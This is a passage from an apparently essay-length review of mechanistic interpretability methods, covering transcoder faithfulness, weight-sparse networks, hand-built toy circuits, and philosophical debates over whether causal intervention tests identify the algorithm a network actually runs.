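This is a serious problem for explanations based on individual features. If a feature disappears when someone retrains the transcoder from a new random start, it is hard to argue that the feature corresponds to a part of the network. But the Jacobian describes only the effects of very small changes, and Shabalin and Piotrowski didn't test faithfulness under larger interventions. Their evidence about cross-layer transcoders is preliminary. Transcoders also picked up some things that neurons missed. For three quarters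 of the two-word phrases Shabalin and Piotrowski tested, the best-matching feature responded most strongly to the phrase itself, while hardly any neurons did.

The features that copy neurons did well in one causal test. Earlier work had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder features that match these neurons, and removing the features' contribution cut the model's accuracy on sums from 94.3 to 30.6 per cent. In this case, researchers can identify the part of the network that each feature represents.

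### Networks with most of their weights at zero

Another approach is to train a network that is readable from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by forcing most of the weights to zero during training. In their sparsest networks, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. The parts needed for simple tasks in Python code were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary networks that predict text equally well. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the remaining weights can be interpreted individually, which is not true of ordinary networks.

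One of these networks predicts whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. Gao and colleagues found that it detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the text so far. If so, a long list should dilute the average and make the network fail, and it did. Long lists also made ordinary networks of similar ability fail. This is better evidence than suppressing a feature and seeing an expected word disappear, because the explanation led the researchers to a mistake nobody had been looking for.

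Studying a sparse network on its own explains only how that network works, so Gao and colleagues also trained sparse networks alongside existing ordinary ones, with "bridges" that translate the activity of one into the other before each layer. In training, they ran hybrids that switch from one network to the other partway through, and adjusted the sparse network until the hybrids made nearly the same predictions as the original. This is a stricter requirement than matching outputs, because the sparse network's intermediate states also have to work inside the original. The results are preliminary, and sparse networks are very inefficient to train. Gao and colleagues have not kept them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

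### Which handles the tests cover

Researchers can test changes to the input, one of the five kinds of handle listed earlier, directly in the full replacement model, which Ameisen and colleagues ran on many different texts. But an attribution graph covers only one text, so a researcher who wants to know what would have happened with Oakland in place of Dallas has to build another.

The tests cover single internal variables best, since Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. But an interventionist wants to know roughly how large each effect will be and in which direction, and a ranking of effects doesn't provide that. Many features may also have no effect to predict. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) reports that removing one cross-layer feature at a time usually changed nothing in two small open models, because the features are highly redundant. On average,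 only about 185 features had any effect in one model and 255 in the other.

That redundancy makes combinations important, as with two activations of 3 where only the larger counts. Suppressing a whole group tests one combination, and swapping Texas for California tests another. These tests show that the features in a group matter together, but not how two groups interact or whether the group contains features that do nothing.

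There is little evidence about conditions outside the original data, and it is not encouraging. The 50 per cent figure comes from ordinary text, and a transcoder can do badly on stranger text, as the scrambled malware request shows. Setting features to negative values also takes the network outside its normal range. Ameisen and colleagues often had to do this to change an answer, so some of their successful interventions involved states that the network might never reach by itself.

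None of these tests retrains the network. If the network were retrained, a researcher would have to repeat the tests and might need a new transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder on a single H100 chip takes about 210 hours for a model with 2 billion parameters and about 3,800 hours for a model with 9 billion.

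## When a replacement gives the right outputs by a different mechanism

A trained substitute can match a layer's outputs on every text tested and still compute them differently. Researchers can rarely check this directly in a real language model, because they don't know how the original layer works. Several have therefore fitted substitutes to small networks whose workings they already knew, and compared the mechanisms.

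### A unit that memorises one input

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, uses a network that takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each, so (0.5, −0.2) becomes (0.5, 0.2). Two ReLU neurons for each number are enough:

|xᵢ| = max(0, xᵢ) + max(0, −xᵢ)

Olah trained transcoders, which are sparse substitutes for a single layer, to imitate this network on random inputs, and they learned almost exactly these neurons. He then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear repeatedly in the training data. When p made up 5 per cent of the data, a transcoder developed a unit that responds to p and outputs p. The network has no such unit. It processes each number independently of the others.

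This can happen only if the training data contains a repeated input and training penalises active units. A transcoder that works like the network needs three active units for p, one for each 1, but a memorising transcoder needs only one. If the penalty for a unit is tanh(activation × decoder length), three units with activation 1 and decoder length 1 have a total penalty of 3 × tanh(1), or about 2.28. A single unit that outputs p with activation 1 has a decoder of length √3 and a penalty of tanh(1.73), or about 0.94. Memorising therefore lowers the penalty by about 1.3 each time p comes up, so the average reduction in the training loss is proportional to the frequency of p multiplied by the weight of the penalty. This fits Olah's finding that the product of repetition and sparsity pressure controls whether memorising units form.

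A simple version of the memorising unit is p × max(0, p·x − 2), where p·x is the sum of the first three numbers. On its own, it gives these outputs:

| First three inputs | Network | Memorising unit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) |
| (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) |
| (−1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) |

The unit's output matches the network's exactly at p. When the first number drops to 0, the network still returns the other two, but the unit returns nothing. A whole transcoder would do better, because its other units would supply some of the missing output. But someone who used the unit to explain the network would wrongly think that the network's second output depends on its first input.

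Language models probably memorise some texts, and a unit like this would describe them correctly in those cases. But a researcher can't tell from the output at p whether the model has memorised the text, because the output is the same either way.

### Comparing slopes

The difference is easy to see in the Jacobian, the table of input-output slopes. These are the slopes at p for the first three numbers:

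| | Network: x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Unit: x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Olah's proposed remedy is Jacobian matching, which adds the squared differences between the two tables to the quantity that training minimises. Here six entries differ by 1, so the penalty is 6. Calculating every entry would take a great deal of computation for a large layer, so Olah compares how the layer and the transcoder respond to a small push in a random direction. If each number in the push is randomly 1 or −1, the squared difference between the responses averages 6 in this example, the same as the full calculation.

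With this penalty the memorising unit disappeared, although the units for the first three numbers remained slightly off. Olah presents the result as preliminary and mentions two problems. First, a transcoder can develop units that do little except correct the slopes. For example, a unit that computes max(0, 10x − 9.99) has a slope of 10 at x = 1, but its activation there is only 0.01, so it adds little to the sparsity penalty. Second, matching the Jacobian perfectly may be the wrong aim. If a network spreads one feature over ten neurons that also help represent other things, its Jacobian will contain weak responses that are only side effects of this sharing, and a good explanation should leave them out.

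*Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, by Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, used Jacobians to measure faithfulness in larger networks. In an 18-layer language model, transcoders seemed to match the original layer less well as they got bigger. One reason for the mismatch is that a transcoder with 50 active units can respond to at most 50 independent directions of change in its input, while the original layer can respond to many more. Lindsey and colleagues therefore replaced the units with small matrices, only a few of which are active at once. Each matrix can respond to many directions, and the new substitutes matched the Jacobian considerably better, but the matrices were harder to interpret.

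Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared Jacobians to get the similarity of about 0.3 in Gemma 3 4B. In that model's late layers, keeping only the original layer's most active neurons matched its Jacobian at least as well as a transcoder did. They also changed the training so that the transcoder's features became combinations of a few neurons, and it still reproduced the layer's output almost as accurately. If such different features reproduce the output about equally well, accuracy alone gives little reason to believe in any particular set.

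### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

A Jacobian covers only very small changes, so researchers have to test a simplified model on new kinds of input to learn whether it stays accurate under larger changes. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues ran such tests in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), before transcoders came into use.

Friedman and colleagues trained small language models to predict which bracket would close next in sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. They simplified the vectors that determine where a model's second layer attends, keeping only the few dimensions along which the vectors varied most. With four dimensions, the simplified models made nearly the same predictions as the originals on familiar bracket patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, the originals were still almost perfect, but the simplified models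 often disagreed with them. The simplification seems to have kept coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, and lost finer distinctions that the originals needed.

Another simplification led to the opposite mistake. Friedman and colleagues made each model attend only to the bracket with the highest score. The original models were right about 75 per cent of the time on brackets nested more deeply than any in training. The simplified models did slightly better, so a researcher who relied on them would have overestimated the originals' accuracy.

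Friedman and colleagues found a similar problem in models trained on Java functions. In the worst case, after they simplified one attention head, the model's predictions for words that had already appeared matched the original's 75 per cent of the time on Java and as little as 61 per cent on other programming languages. But agreement did not clearly differ between ordinary and more deeply nested Java, so it can fall on one kind of unfamiliar input and not on another.

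Researchers now train transcoders on much broader data, which should help with gaps of this kind but doesn't guarantee the right mechanism. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, tested this on a language model they had trained on children's stories. Each of its MLP layers has 8,192 neurons, exactly 8 of which can be active at once. Korznikov and colleagues gave a transcoder the same number of units and the same limit, so an exact copy of the layer was possible.

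The transcoder's outputs had a normalised error of only 1 per cent. But when Korznikov and colleagues compared what each neuron adds to the output with the closest match in the transcoder, the average cosine similarity was 0.709, or an angle of about 45 degrees. A sparse autoencoder did worse, at 0.465. Rarely active neurons may account for some of the mismatch, because they count as much as common ones in this average but have little effect on the error. Even so, a researcher who saw only the 1 per cent error would have overestimated how well the transcoder had recovered the layer's parts.

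### Two steps turned into one

A substitute can also be right on all its inputs and still leave out a step. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a study in the programme of the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, demonstrates this with a network whose weights the researchers set by hand. Its inputs a, b, c and d are each 1 for true or −1 for false. The network checks whether exactly one of a and b is true and exactly one of c and d is true. Its first layer computes four intermediate values:

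e = max(0, a − b − 1)

f = max(0, b − a − 1)

g = max(0, c − d − 1)

h = max(0, d − c − 1)

The second layer combines them into the answer:

i = max(0, e + f + g + h − 1)

If a and c are true and b and d are false, then e and g are 1, f and h are 0, and the answer is 1.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder, whose units can write to later layers as well as their own, on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 units for each layer. It reproduced both layers perfectly, but none of its second-layer units was ever active. Only eight first-layer units contributed, and together they formed a lookup table. Four of them detected the four inputs whose answer is "true" and wrote the intermediate values and the answer at the same time. The other four detected when one of the pairs matched. Separate transcoders for each layer also reproduced everything perfectly, and the second one worked from e,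 f, g and h, as the network does.

Changing the inputs doesn't reveal the cross-layer transcoder's shortcut, but erasing an intermediate value does:

| Change to a = 1, b = −1, c = 1, d = −1 | Network's answer | Shortcut's answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Set d to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Erase e before the second layer reads it | 0 | 1 |

The study attributes this to the sparsity penalty, which depends on the length of a unit's decoder vectors joined together. A unit that writes to nine layers, with a decoder vector of length 1 for each, has a combined length of √9, or 3, while nine units that each write to one layer have a total length of 9. Making an early unit write to later layers therefore adds less to the penalty than activating new units there. In designs that only limit the number of active units, writing to more layers doesn't count towards the limit.

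The researchers suggest adding up the lengths of a unit's decoder vectors instead, which would make the penalty the same for both options. Someone who briefly tried this on a Qwen 3 model reported that it hardly changed how active units were spread across the layers. This suggests that the fix may not be simple, though it doesn't show whether the change preserved more of the intermediate steps.

### Do real language models lose steps too?

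The study also tested real language models for signs of this. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active units in the first layer as in later ones, but separate transcoders trained together showed no such imbalance. In graphs for Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contributions to the answer came from the first two layers of the cross-layer transcoder, whereas all the layers contributed when separate transcoders were used.

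*Cross-Layer TopK* reports a less extreme pattern for Qwen3-8B-Base. Its cross-layer transcoder had 360 active units, an average of 10 for each of 36 layers. The third layer received 13.8, although it is easy to reconstruct, and the last received 0.9. The sixteenth layer received the most, at 14.4, so the active units were not all in the early layers. Neither pattern proves that a replacement has skipped a step, because a layer with few active units might have little to compute.

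The most specific example involves the MIT licence, a standard text that allows people to "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell" copies of software. With separate transcoders, the researchers found some features in Gemma that respond to lists of present-tense verbs and favour another such verb, and others that favour forms of "sell". This suggests that the model uses general grammar as well as its memory of the licence. The cross-layer transcoder had no counterpart to the verb-list features, and its graph suggested pure memorisation.

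The researchers then had a language model write 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs. The verb features were active at the expected places in 11 of these prompts and in none of 20 control prompts, which is fairly good evidence that the features aren't specific to the licence. Suppressing them also made the model write "selling" instead of "sell", but that is weaker evidence, because the features are close to the end of the network and directly favour present-tense verbs. Removing their effect was therefore likely to help other forms. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know the model's true mechanism, and that the intermediate step might be an artefact of using separate transcoders.

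One person who discussed the study thought it should have shown inputs on which the shortcut disagrees with the network, since he cared about faithfulness only where it affected predictions about unfamiliar inputs. He suggested trying inputs other than 1 and −1. One of the researchers replied that two different mechanisms can agree even on unfamiliar inputs, as when one program multiplies by repeated addition and another uses the method taught in school.

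The study's own network supports that reply. We can build a shortcut for the answer from four units, one of which is:

max(0, a − b + c − d − 3)

The other three swap a with b, c with d, or both. The sum of these four units equals the network's output for every input between −1 and 1. The two differ only outside that range. If a is 2, b is −1, and c and d are both 1, the network gives 1 and the shortcut gives 0. A researcher could therefore test any number of inputs within the normal range and never discover that the shortcut has no second step.

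Another objection was that a single layer can compute this function, so it may not matter that the transcoder used only one. It wouldn't matter if the goal were only to reproduce the network's outputs, but the researchers wanted to learn how the network computes them.

The small size of the example is a more serious limitation, which the researchers acknowledge. A lookup table needs few units when there are only 16 inputs. With ten pairs instead of two, it would need 1,024 units to recognise all the "true" cases, while a two-layer network would need only 21 neurons. Real language models process far more combinations, so a transcoder may often have to learn the intermediate steps.

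### Copenhagen and Denmark

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic noticed a similar loss in their own graphs for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With separate transcoders, the graph showed the chain of seven Copenhagen features. It also showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which Copenhagen and Denmark features kept strengthening each other. The cross-layer graph shows neither the chain nor this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues say that if the original model also has this interaction, the cross-layer transcoder is mechanistically unfaithful here.

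They also count the shorter paths as one of the method's most important advantages. For one analogy about capital cities, the average path from the prompt to the output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders. Shorter paths reduce the risk that one missing feature will break the chain.

It makes sense to treat the two simplifications differently. Seven Copenhagen features in a row may be one piece of information that the model progressively strengthens, in which case drawing them as one loses little. Denmark is a different piece of information, and the model may need it to reach the answer. To distinguish such cases, the ICML study suggests checking whether the intermediate feature points in a different direction from the final one and whether blocking its path to later layers destroys the behaviour. In the hand-built network, e passes both checks.

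### A harmless idealisation or a false mechanism?

A description can leave out a step and still be true. In the hand-built network, the answer is "true" when a and c are true and b and d are false. Saying only this leaves out e and g, which is abstraction in Weisberg's sense. The cross-layer graph instead includes e and g but shows the inputs producing the answer directly, with no connection from e or g to the answer. It therefore falsely implies that erasing e would not change the answer.

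Strevens could accept the shorter statement as an explanation of why the network gives this answer to these inputs. He would have to reject the graph as an account of how the network produces the answer, because the graph treats a difference-maker as irrelevant. The memorising unit fails even as an account of which inputs the outputs depend on, since it makes the second output depend on the first input.

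The shortcut is easier to defend on Potochnik's view. A researcher who only wants to know which inputs lead to which answers is looking for a causal pattern that the lookup table gets right, and the table's errors about e fall outside that pattern. Elgin could add that the table exemplifies something real, namely which four inputs count as "true". But the table doesn't show that the network checks each pair separately, so it would be a poor guide for someone trying to understand the method.

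On Woodward's account, the shortcut shows how changing the inputs would change the answer, but not how changing e would. It can therefore count as a good explanation of what would happen if d were true and a bad one of what would happen if something interfered with the first layer's results. Causal abstraction leads to the same conclusion. A one-step model of the network is an exact abstraction of it if only interventions on the inputs count. If interventions on e count as well, any model that contains e has to specify how the answer depends on it.

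The difference in mechanism matters most when a researcher wants to know whether a language model computes an answer or has memorised it. Suppose one model does a sum in stages and another retrieves the answer it memorised from its training data. A replacement model that merges several steps into one may produce the same kind of graph for both, because it omits the steps the researcher is asking about. She then can't use the graph to tell whether a model computed its answer.

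Olah distinguishes this problem from that of a substitute that describes the true mechanism in an unnecessarily complicated way, which makes it harder to understand but not misleading. The "_6 + _9" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku are a borderline case. Lindsey and colleagues call the lookup-table description of addition accurate in some sense, but think it misses important structure. Other research suggests that language models arrange numbers geometrically, so that simple transformations can add them. If so, a list of digit combinations might correctly predict the effects of many interventions without revealing the rule that connects the combinations.

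Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set a stricter standard than behavioural faithfulness, which requires only that an explanation and the model produce the same outputs. They call an explanation explanatorily faithful, over a given range of data, to the extent that the intermediate activations it gives for each layer closely match the model's.

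This definition rules out many surrogates, but taken literally it doesn't rule out the shortcut. The cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly on all 16 inputs, so the intermediate activations match. Olah makes a related argument about ordinary transcoders. If two sorting programs have the same memory contents after every operation, they are probably using the same algorithm, so having to match the network layer by layer should limit how much a transcoder's algorithm can differ from the network's. But a cross-layer transcoder can compute both layers' outputs directly from the original inputs, without using the first to compute the second, so matching every layer doesn't guarantee the same steps.

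Ayonrinde and Jaburi go beyond their definition by adding that an explanation must match the model's mechanisms and causal structure. To check that, researchers have to change the intermediate activations as well as compare them. They also require explanations in mechanistic interpretability to be "ontic", meaning that the explanations refer to things really in the network. They contrast these with explanations that use idealisations to make something easier to understand or predict. By that standard, the shortcut could still be a useful rule of thumb but not an explanation of the mechanism.

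A defender of cross-layer transcoders could reply that Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the right level of detail depends on what the explanation is for. They endorse the saying that one can interpret a neural network only "at a given scale of precision". This is a good defence of drawing seven Copenhagen features as one. It doesn't help with the hand-built network, because the claim that the answer would survive the loss of e is false at every level of detail. The question is still open for Denmark. A researcher could help settle it by suppressing the Denmark features partway through the original model, then checking whether the later Copenhagen features weaken and whether the model still completes the analogy.

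## Whether too many algorithms pass the intervention test

Erasing an intermediate value exposes a replacement model that has skipped a step, as it did with the cross-layer transcoder. But passing such a test is little evidence that an algorithm is the right one unless wrong algorithms usually fail. Philosophers faced this problem decades ago when they asked what makes it true that a physical object is running one program rather than another.

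### A rock that runs every program

Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton, a simple kind of program that moves between states by fixed rules. Take a program that alternates between states A and B. Over four seconds, a rock passes through four different physical states, s₁ to s₄, as it warms in the sun. If we define A as "s₁ or s₃" and B as "s₂ or s₄", the rock goes through A, B, A, B, as the program requires. We could match the rock to any other sequence of states in the same way. John Searle similarly claimed in 1992 that, by the usual definition of computation, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar. Both were arguing against the idea that having a mind means running the right program.

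David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a program also specifies what would have happened under other conditions. If the program moves from A to B on receiving a 1 and stays in A on receiving a 0, an object that runs it must be disposed to do both. The rock's states were matched only to one actual run. Chalmers also argued that a program's state usually has parts, like the cells of a computer's memory. Each part must correspond to a separate part of the object, and the object's parts must affect one another as the program's do. He needed this second requirement because a rock with a clock and a dial attached would meet the first for any program that takes no input.

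Geiger, Harding and Icard use causal abstraction to make Chalmers's idea precise. But they let researchers translate a network's activity into new variables first, which again allows too many algorithms to pass the intervention test.

### A translation that contains the answers

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any translation is allowed, every algorithm for a task passes the interchange test on every network that does the task. The proof needs five assumptions:

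- Someone could list the possible inputs one by one, as with texts and digital images.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activity.
- In every layer, there is some activity that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm, with a neuron for each variable in the right order and at least one to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answers when nobody intervenes.

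The second assumption is the most surprising, but Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the networks behind most language models, almost certainly satisfy it before training if their numbers have unlimited precision.

The hand-built network that judges whether two pairs are alike helps show how the proof works. Its correct circuit compares A₁ with A₂ and A₃ with A₄. The rival circuit, which compares A₁ with A₃ and A₂ with A₄, predicted only half of the 256 swaps. No translation of the first hidden layer can make the rival predict them all, because this network violates the proof's second assumption. The inputs (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0) produce the same activity in that layer, but A₁ matches A₃ in only one of them.

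Now add two units to that layer, one copying x₁ and the other copying x₃, and let nothing later in the network read them. The network's answers stay the same, but its 16 inputs now produce 16 different patterns of activity. We can rescue the rival as follows:

1. Number the patterns from 1 to 16 and label each with its number twice, so that pattern 5 becomes (5, 5).
2. Let the first number stand for the rival's first variable and the second number for its second variable. This works because each number identifies the whole input.
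3. A swap now produces a mixed label such as (5, 9), which no input produces, so we can choose what activity it stands for.
4. If the rival predicts "no" for that mixture, choose an activity that makes the rest of the network answer "no", such as h₁ = 3 with h₂, h₃ and h₄ at 0. If it predicts "yes", set h₁ and h₃ both to 3.

There are 240 mixed labels, and we can replace 3 with a different number for each, so that no two labels share an activity. The rival now predicts all 256 swaps correctly, because we looked up its predictions and wrote them into the translation. The two units that made this possible have no effect on anything the network does.

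### Untrained networks pass too

A proof that a translation exists doesn't mean anyone would find it in practice. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained translations of increasing power, from linear ones to reversible neural networks with several layers.

The first test used a network that had learned the same-or-different task. With linear translations, the algorithm that checks both pairs matched the network much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, which seems to show where the network makes the comparison. With non-linear translations, the match was nearly perfect in every layer. The most powerful translation scored over 80 per cent even on an untrained network with random weights.

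A third algorithm, which copies the first object and then computes the answer in one step, stayed near 50 per cent with every translation. Sutter and colleagues think their translations weren't powerful enough to find the match. Geiger, Harding and Icard take the experiments to show that such matches are strikingly hard to find, but only this algorithm's match was hard to find.

The other main experiment used Pythia, a family of small language models. A typical prompt was "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the first or the second name is repeated. The algorithm then answers with the other name. Of the four sizes tested, from 31 to 410 million parameters, only the two largest learned the task. Yet with random weights, models of all four sizes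 matched the algorithm on 100 per cent of swaps, and the two smallest matched it less well after training.

The untrained models break the fifth assumption, so the theorem doesn't cover them, but they make the problem look worse. A network can't be following a method for a task it can't do, so the method must have come from the translation, which is itself a trained network.

The translation didn't generalise very well, and it failed when Sutter and colleagues tested it on names that weren't in its training data. Linear translations also gave more sensible results. The largest model began to learn the task at about step 3,000 of its training. The linear match improved roughly as the model did, while an eight-layer translation matched almost perfectly from the start.

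An untrained network therefore makes a good control. If a search succeeds as well on random weights as on trained ones, its success is not evidence of what training produced. Researchers faced a similar difficulty with probes, which are small models trained to read information out of a network's activity. A powerful probe can compute or memorise the information on its own, and researchers never agreed on how powerful a probe should be.

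### Recovering a variable that the circuit lacks

The translation that rescued the rival was an arbitrary table. Geiger, Harding and Icard's second circuit for the same-or-different task needs a much shorter one, so it is harder to dismiss. That circuit has D₁ for the first pair and D₂ for the final answer, which C copies, but nothing that corresponds to B₂. The translation sets B₁ equal to D₁ and makes B₂ 1 when D₁ and D₂ are equal:

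| First pair | Second pair | D₁ | D₂ | B₁ | B₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | Matches | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Matches | Differs | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Differs | Matches | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Differs | Differs | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

B₂ is right in every row. The oddity appears when someone tries to set these variables, because she has to rewire D₂ each time:

| To set | Change to D₁ | Change to D₂ |
|---|---|---|
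| B₁ to 1 | Fix it at 1 | Make it 1 only when A₃ and A₄ match |
| B₁ to 0 | Fix it at 0 | Make it 1 only when A₃ and A₄ differ |
| B₂ to 1 | None | Make it 1 only when A₁ and A₂ match |
| B₂ to 0 | None | Make it 1 only when A₁ and A₂ differ |

The right change also depends on what she has already done. If she has set B₁ to 1 and then wants B₂ to be 0, she has to fix D₂ at 0 whatever the inputs are.

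In the original circuit, copying the value of B₂ from a run on (1, 1, 1, 0) into a run on (1, 0, 1, 1) turned "no" into "yes". In the second circuit, D₂ is 0 on both inputs, so copying it changes nothing. To get "yes", she has to set D₂ to 1, and she can work this out only by asking what the original algorithm would output.

Geiger, Harding and Icard think that a pure interventionist has no objection here, since the translation gives perfect control. But Woodward requires distinct causes to be variables that someone can set independently, which suggests an objection. Once D₁ is fixed, nobody can change B₂ without changing D₂, which is already the answer. Setting B₂ therefore looks more like writing in the answer than changing one of its causes. Geiger et al. could reply, correctly, that C is a separate variable that someone could still set on its own, but C only copies an answer the circuit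 has already reached.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

The problem also arises without elaborate translations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found many competing explanations using only groups of neurons and ranges of activation. They ask whether explanations are identifiable, meaning that only one explanation of a given behaviour meets a given standard.

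They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to search exhaustively, and they did so in two ways.

The first way starts with the network. They tried deleting every possible combination of neurons and connections, and kept each remaining circuit that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in all.

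The second way starts with an algorithm. XOR can be written as "at least one input is 1, but not both", as "the first is 1 and the second isn't, or the other way round", or as dozens of other formulas. Méloux and colleagues tried two formulas and looked for groups of neurons that behaved like their intermediate steps in every swap. Both formulas had perfect mappings, 159 in total, even after the researchers discarded any mapping contained in a larger one.

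Bigger networks had more explanations. These are the median totals when they repeated the searches with hidden layers of different widths:

| Neurons in each hidden layer | Interpretations of circuits | Perfect mappings of algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

No network had exactly one interpretation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one mapping. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to about four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

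These totals exaggerate the disagreement. A circuit with one useless connection added counts as another circuit, although Strevens would remove the connection. Two mappings of one algorithm count as incompatible if they use different neurons, but both can be right, because a network may store information in its first hidden layer and pass it to its second. XOR is also an easy test. Apart from the random noise that Méloux and colleagues added, it has only four inputs, so an explanation has few chances to fail.

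The two formulas are harder to explain away, because they describe different intermediate steps and both passed every swap. Méloux and colleagues compare this to physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics posit different things but make the same predictions. They suggest that having several explanations may not bother someone who only wants to predict or control a network. It should still concern anyone who wants to know which steps the network takes.

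### When two explanations are really one

Some of these rivals may be the same explanation in different words. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They use this definition to test whether two networks work alike without first describing how either works.

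The test first alters parts of each network that don't matter for the task, producing variants that should work in the same way. It then checks whether each network's activity is closer to its own variant's or to the other network's. If the two networks share a method, each one's activity should be closer to its own variant's only about half the time, which gives a score of 1. If it is always closer to its own variant's, the score is 0.

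Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks that check whether ten numbers are the numbers 1 to 10 in some order. They wrote six methods by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and generated 100 networks for each. Networks with the same method scored high. Two different sorting methods scored 0.43 on average, and a sorting method paired with a counting method scored 0.01. They then compared Pythia models with GPT-2 models on completing a sentence with the right name. Earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits for this task. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them.

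The intermediate score of 0.43 suggests that sameness of method comes in degrees, so there may be no exact answer to how many algorithms a network runs. But the definition can't settle which translations to allow. If any translation is allowed, Sutter and colleagues' theorem implies that all algorithms for a task have the same implementations among the networks it covers, and so count as equivalent. Sun and Toneva avoid this by tying each interpretation to a chosen level of abstraction and by comparing activity only through linear transformations. Applying their test also requires knowing which parts of a network don't matter, which is already part of an explanation.

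### Allowing only linear translations

The most common response is to allow only linear translations, such as rotations. There is some reason for this beyond convenience. A neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, so the next layer can easily use information that a weighted sum would extract. The restriction also excludes the second circuit. In terms of D₁ and D₂, the translation is:

B₂ = 1 − D₁ − D₂ + 2D₁D₂

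The last term multiplies two variables, so no linear formula gives the same values.

Looking only for linear matches requires researchers to assume that networks store information linearly, which is part of what they hoped to find out. Some recurrent networks store it non-linearly. If a researcher finds no linear match for a variable in one of these, she may wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use that variable.

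Restricting translations to linear ones also doesn't remove every false match. Sutter and colleagues found that a linear translation sometimes gave the algorithm's answer more often than the model gave the right answer without any intervention, so the translation may have computed part of the answer itself. Méloux and colleagues' rival formulas needed no rotation, so the restriction doesn't exclude them. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case whether linearity is plausible, and admit they can't formally justify their own inclination towards it.

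### Implementing an algorithm without being explained by it

Geiger, Harding and Icard prefer to keep the permissive definition and deny that every algorithm a network implements explains its behaviour. They find it hard to see what more anyone could ask for when considering one system with one completely specified behaviour. But researchers have seen only a small sample of a network's behaviour and want to know what it will do with new inputs or after further training.

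Their example is a child who can say whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces both match or both differ. If she compares the items in each pair and then compares the results, she should also succeed with a pair of arrows, as long as she can tell up from down. If she fails, whatever she used to compare the faces didn't represent sameness in general. A translation that doesn't reflect how the system works gives no reason to expect success with arrows.

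This position is reasonable, but it makes "the network implements this algorithm" a much weaker claim than it sounds. It also weakens claims about what a network represents if they rest on causal role alone, because a network that implements every algorithm for a task would have something playing the role of every variable in each one. By this standard, a researcher who reports only that her swaps succeeded has not yet offered an explanation, until she shows that it holds for new cases.

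### Predicting which new answers will be right

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether known algorithms help predict whether a language model will answer unfamiliar questions correctly. They used five tasks and an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.

Suppose the task is to say whether an item's price lies between two others, and earlier work has used linear translations to locate the relevant variables. Huang and colleagues copy the value of one variable from a new question into several questions the model is known to answer correctly. If the model then gives the answers the algorithm predicts, it has probably computed that variable correctly, so they predict that its answer to the new question is right.

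They scored each method by how often it ranks a right answer above a wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. These are some of the results on unfamiliar questions:

| Change to the questions | Copying the variables | The model's own confidence | A probe on the last word of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices in lira instead of dollars | 0.856 | 0.631 | 0.627 |
| Names from another language | 0.997 | 0.767 | 0.607 |

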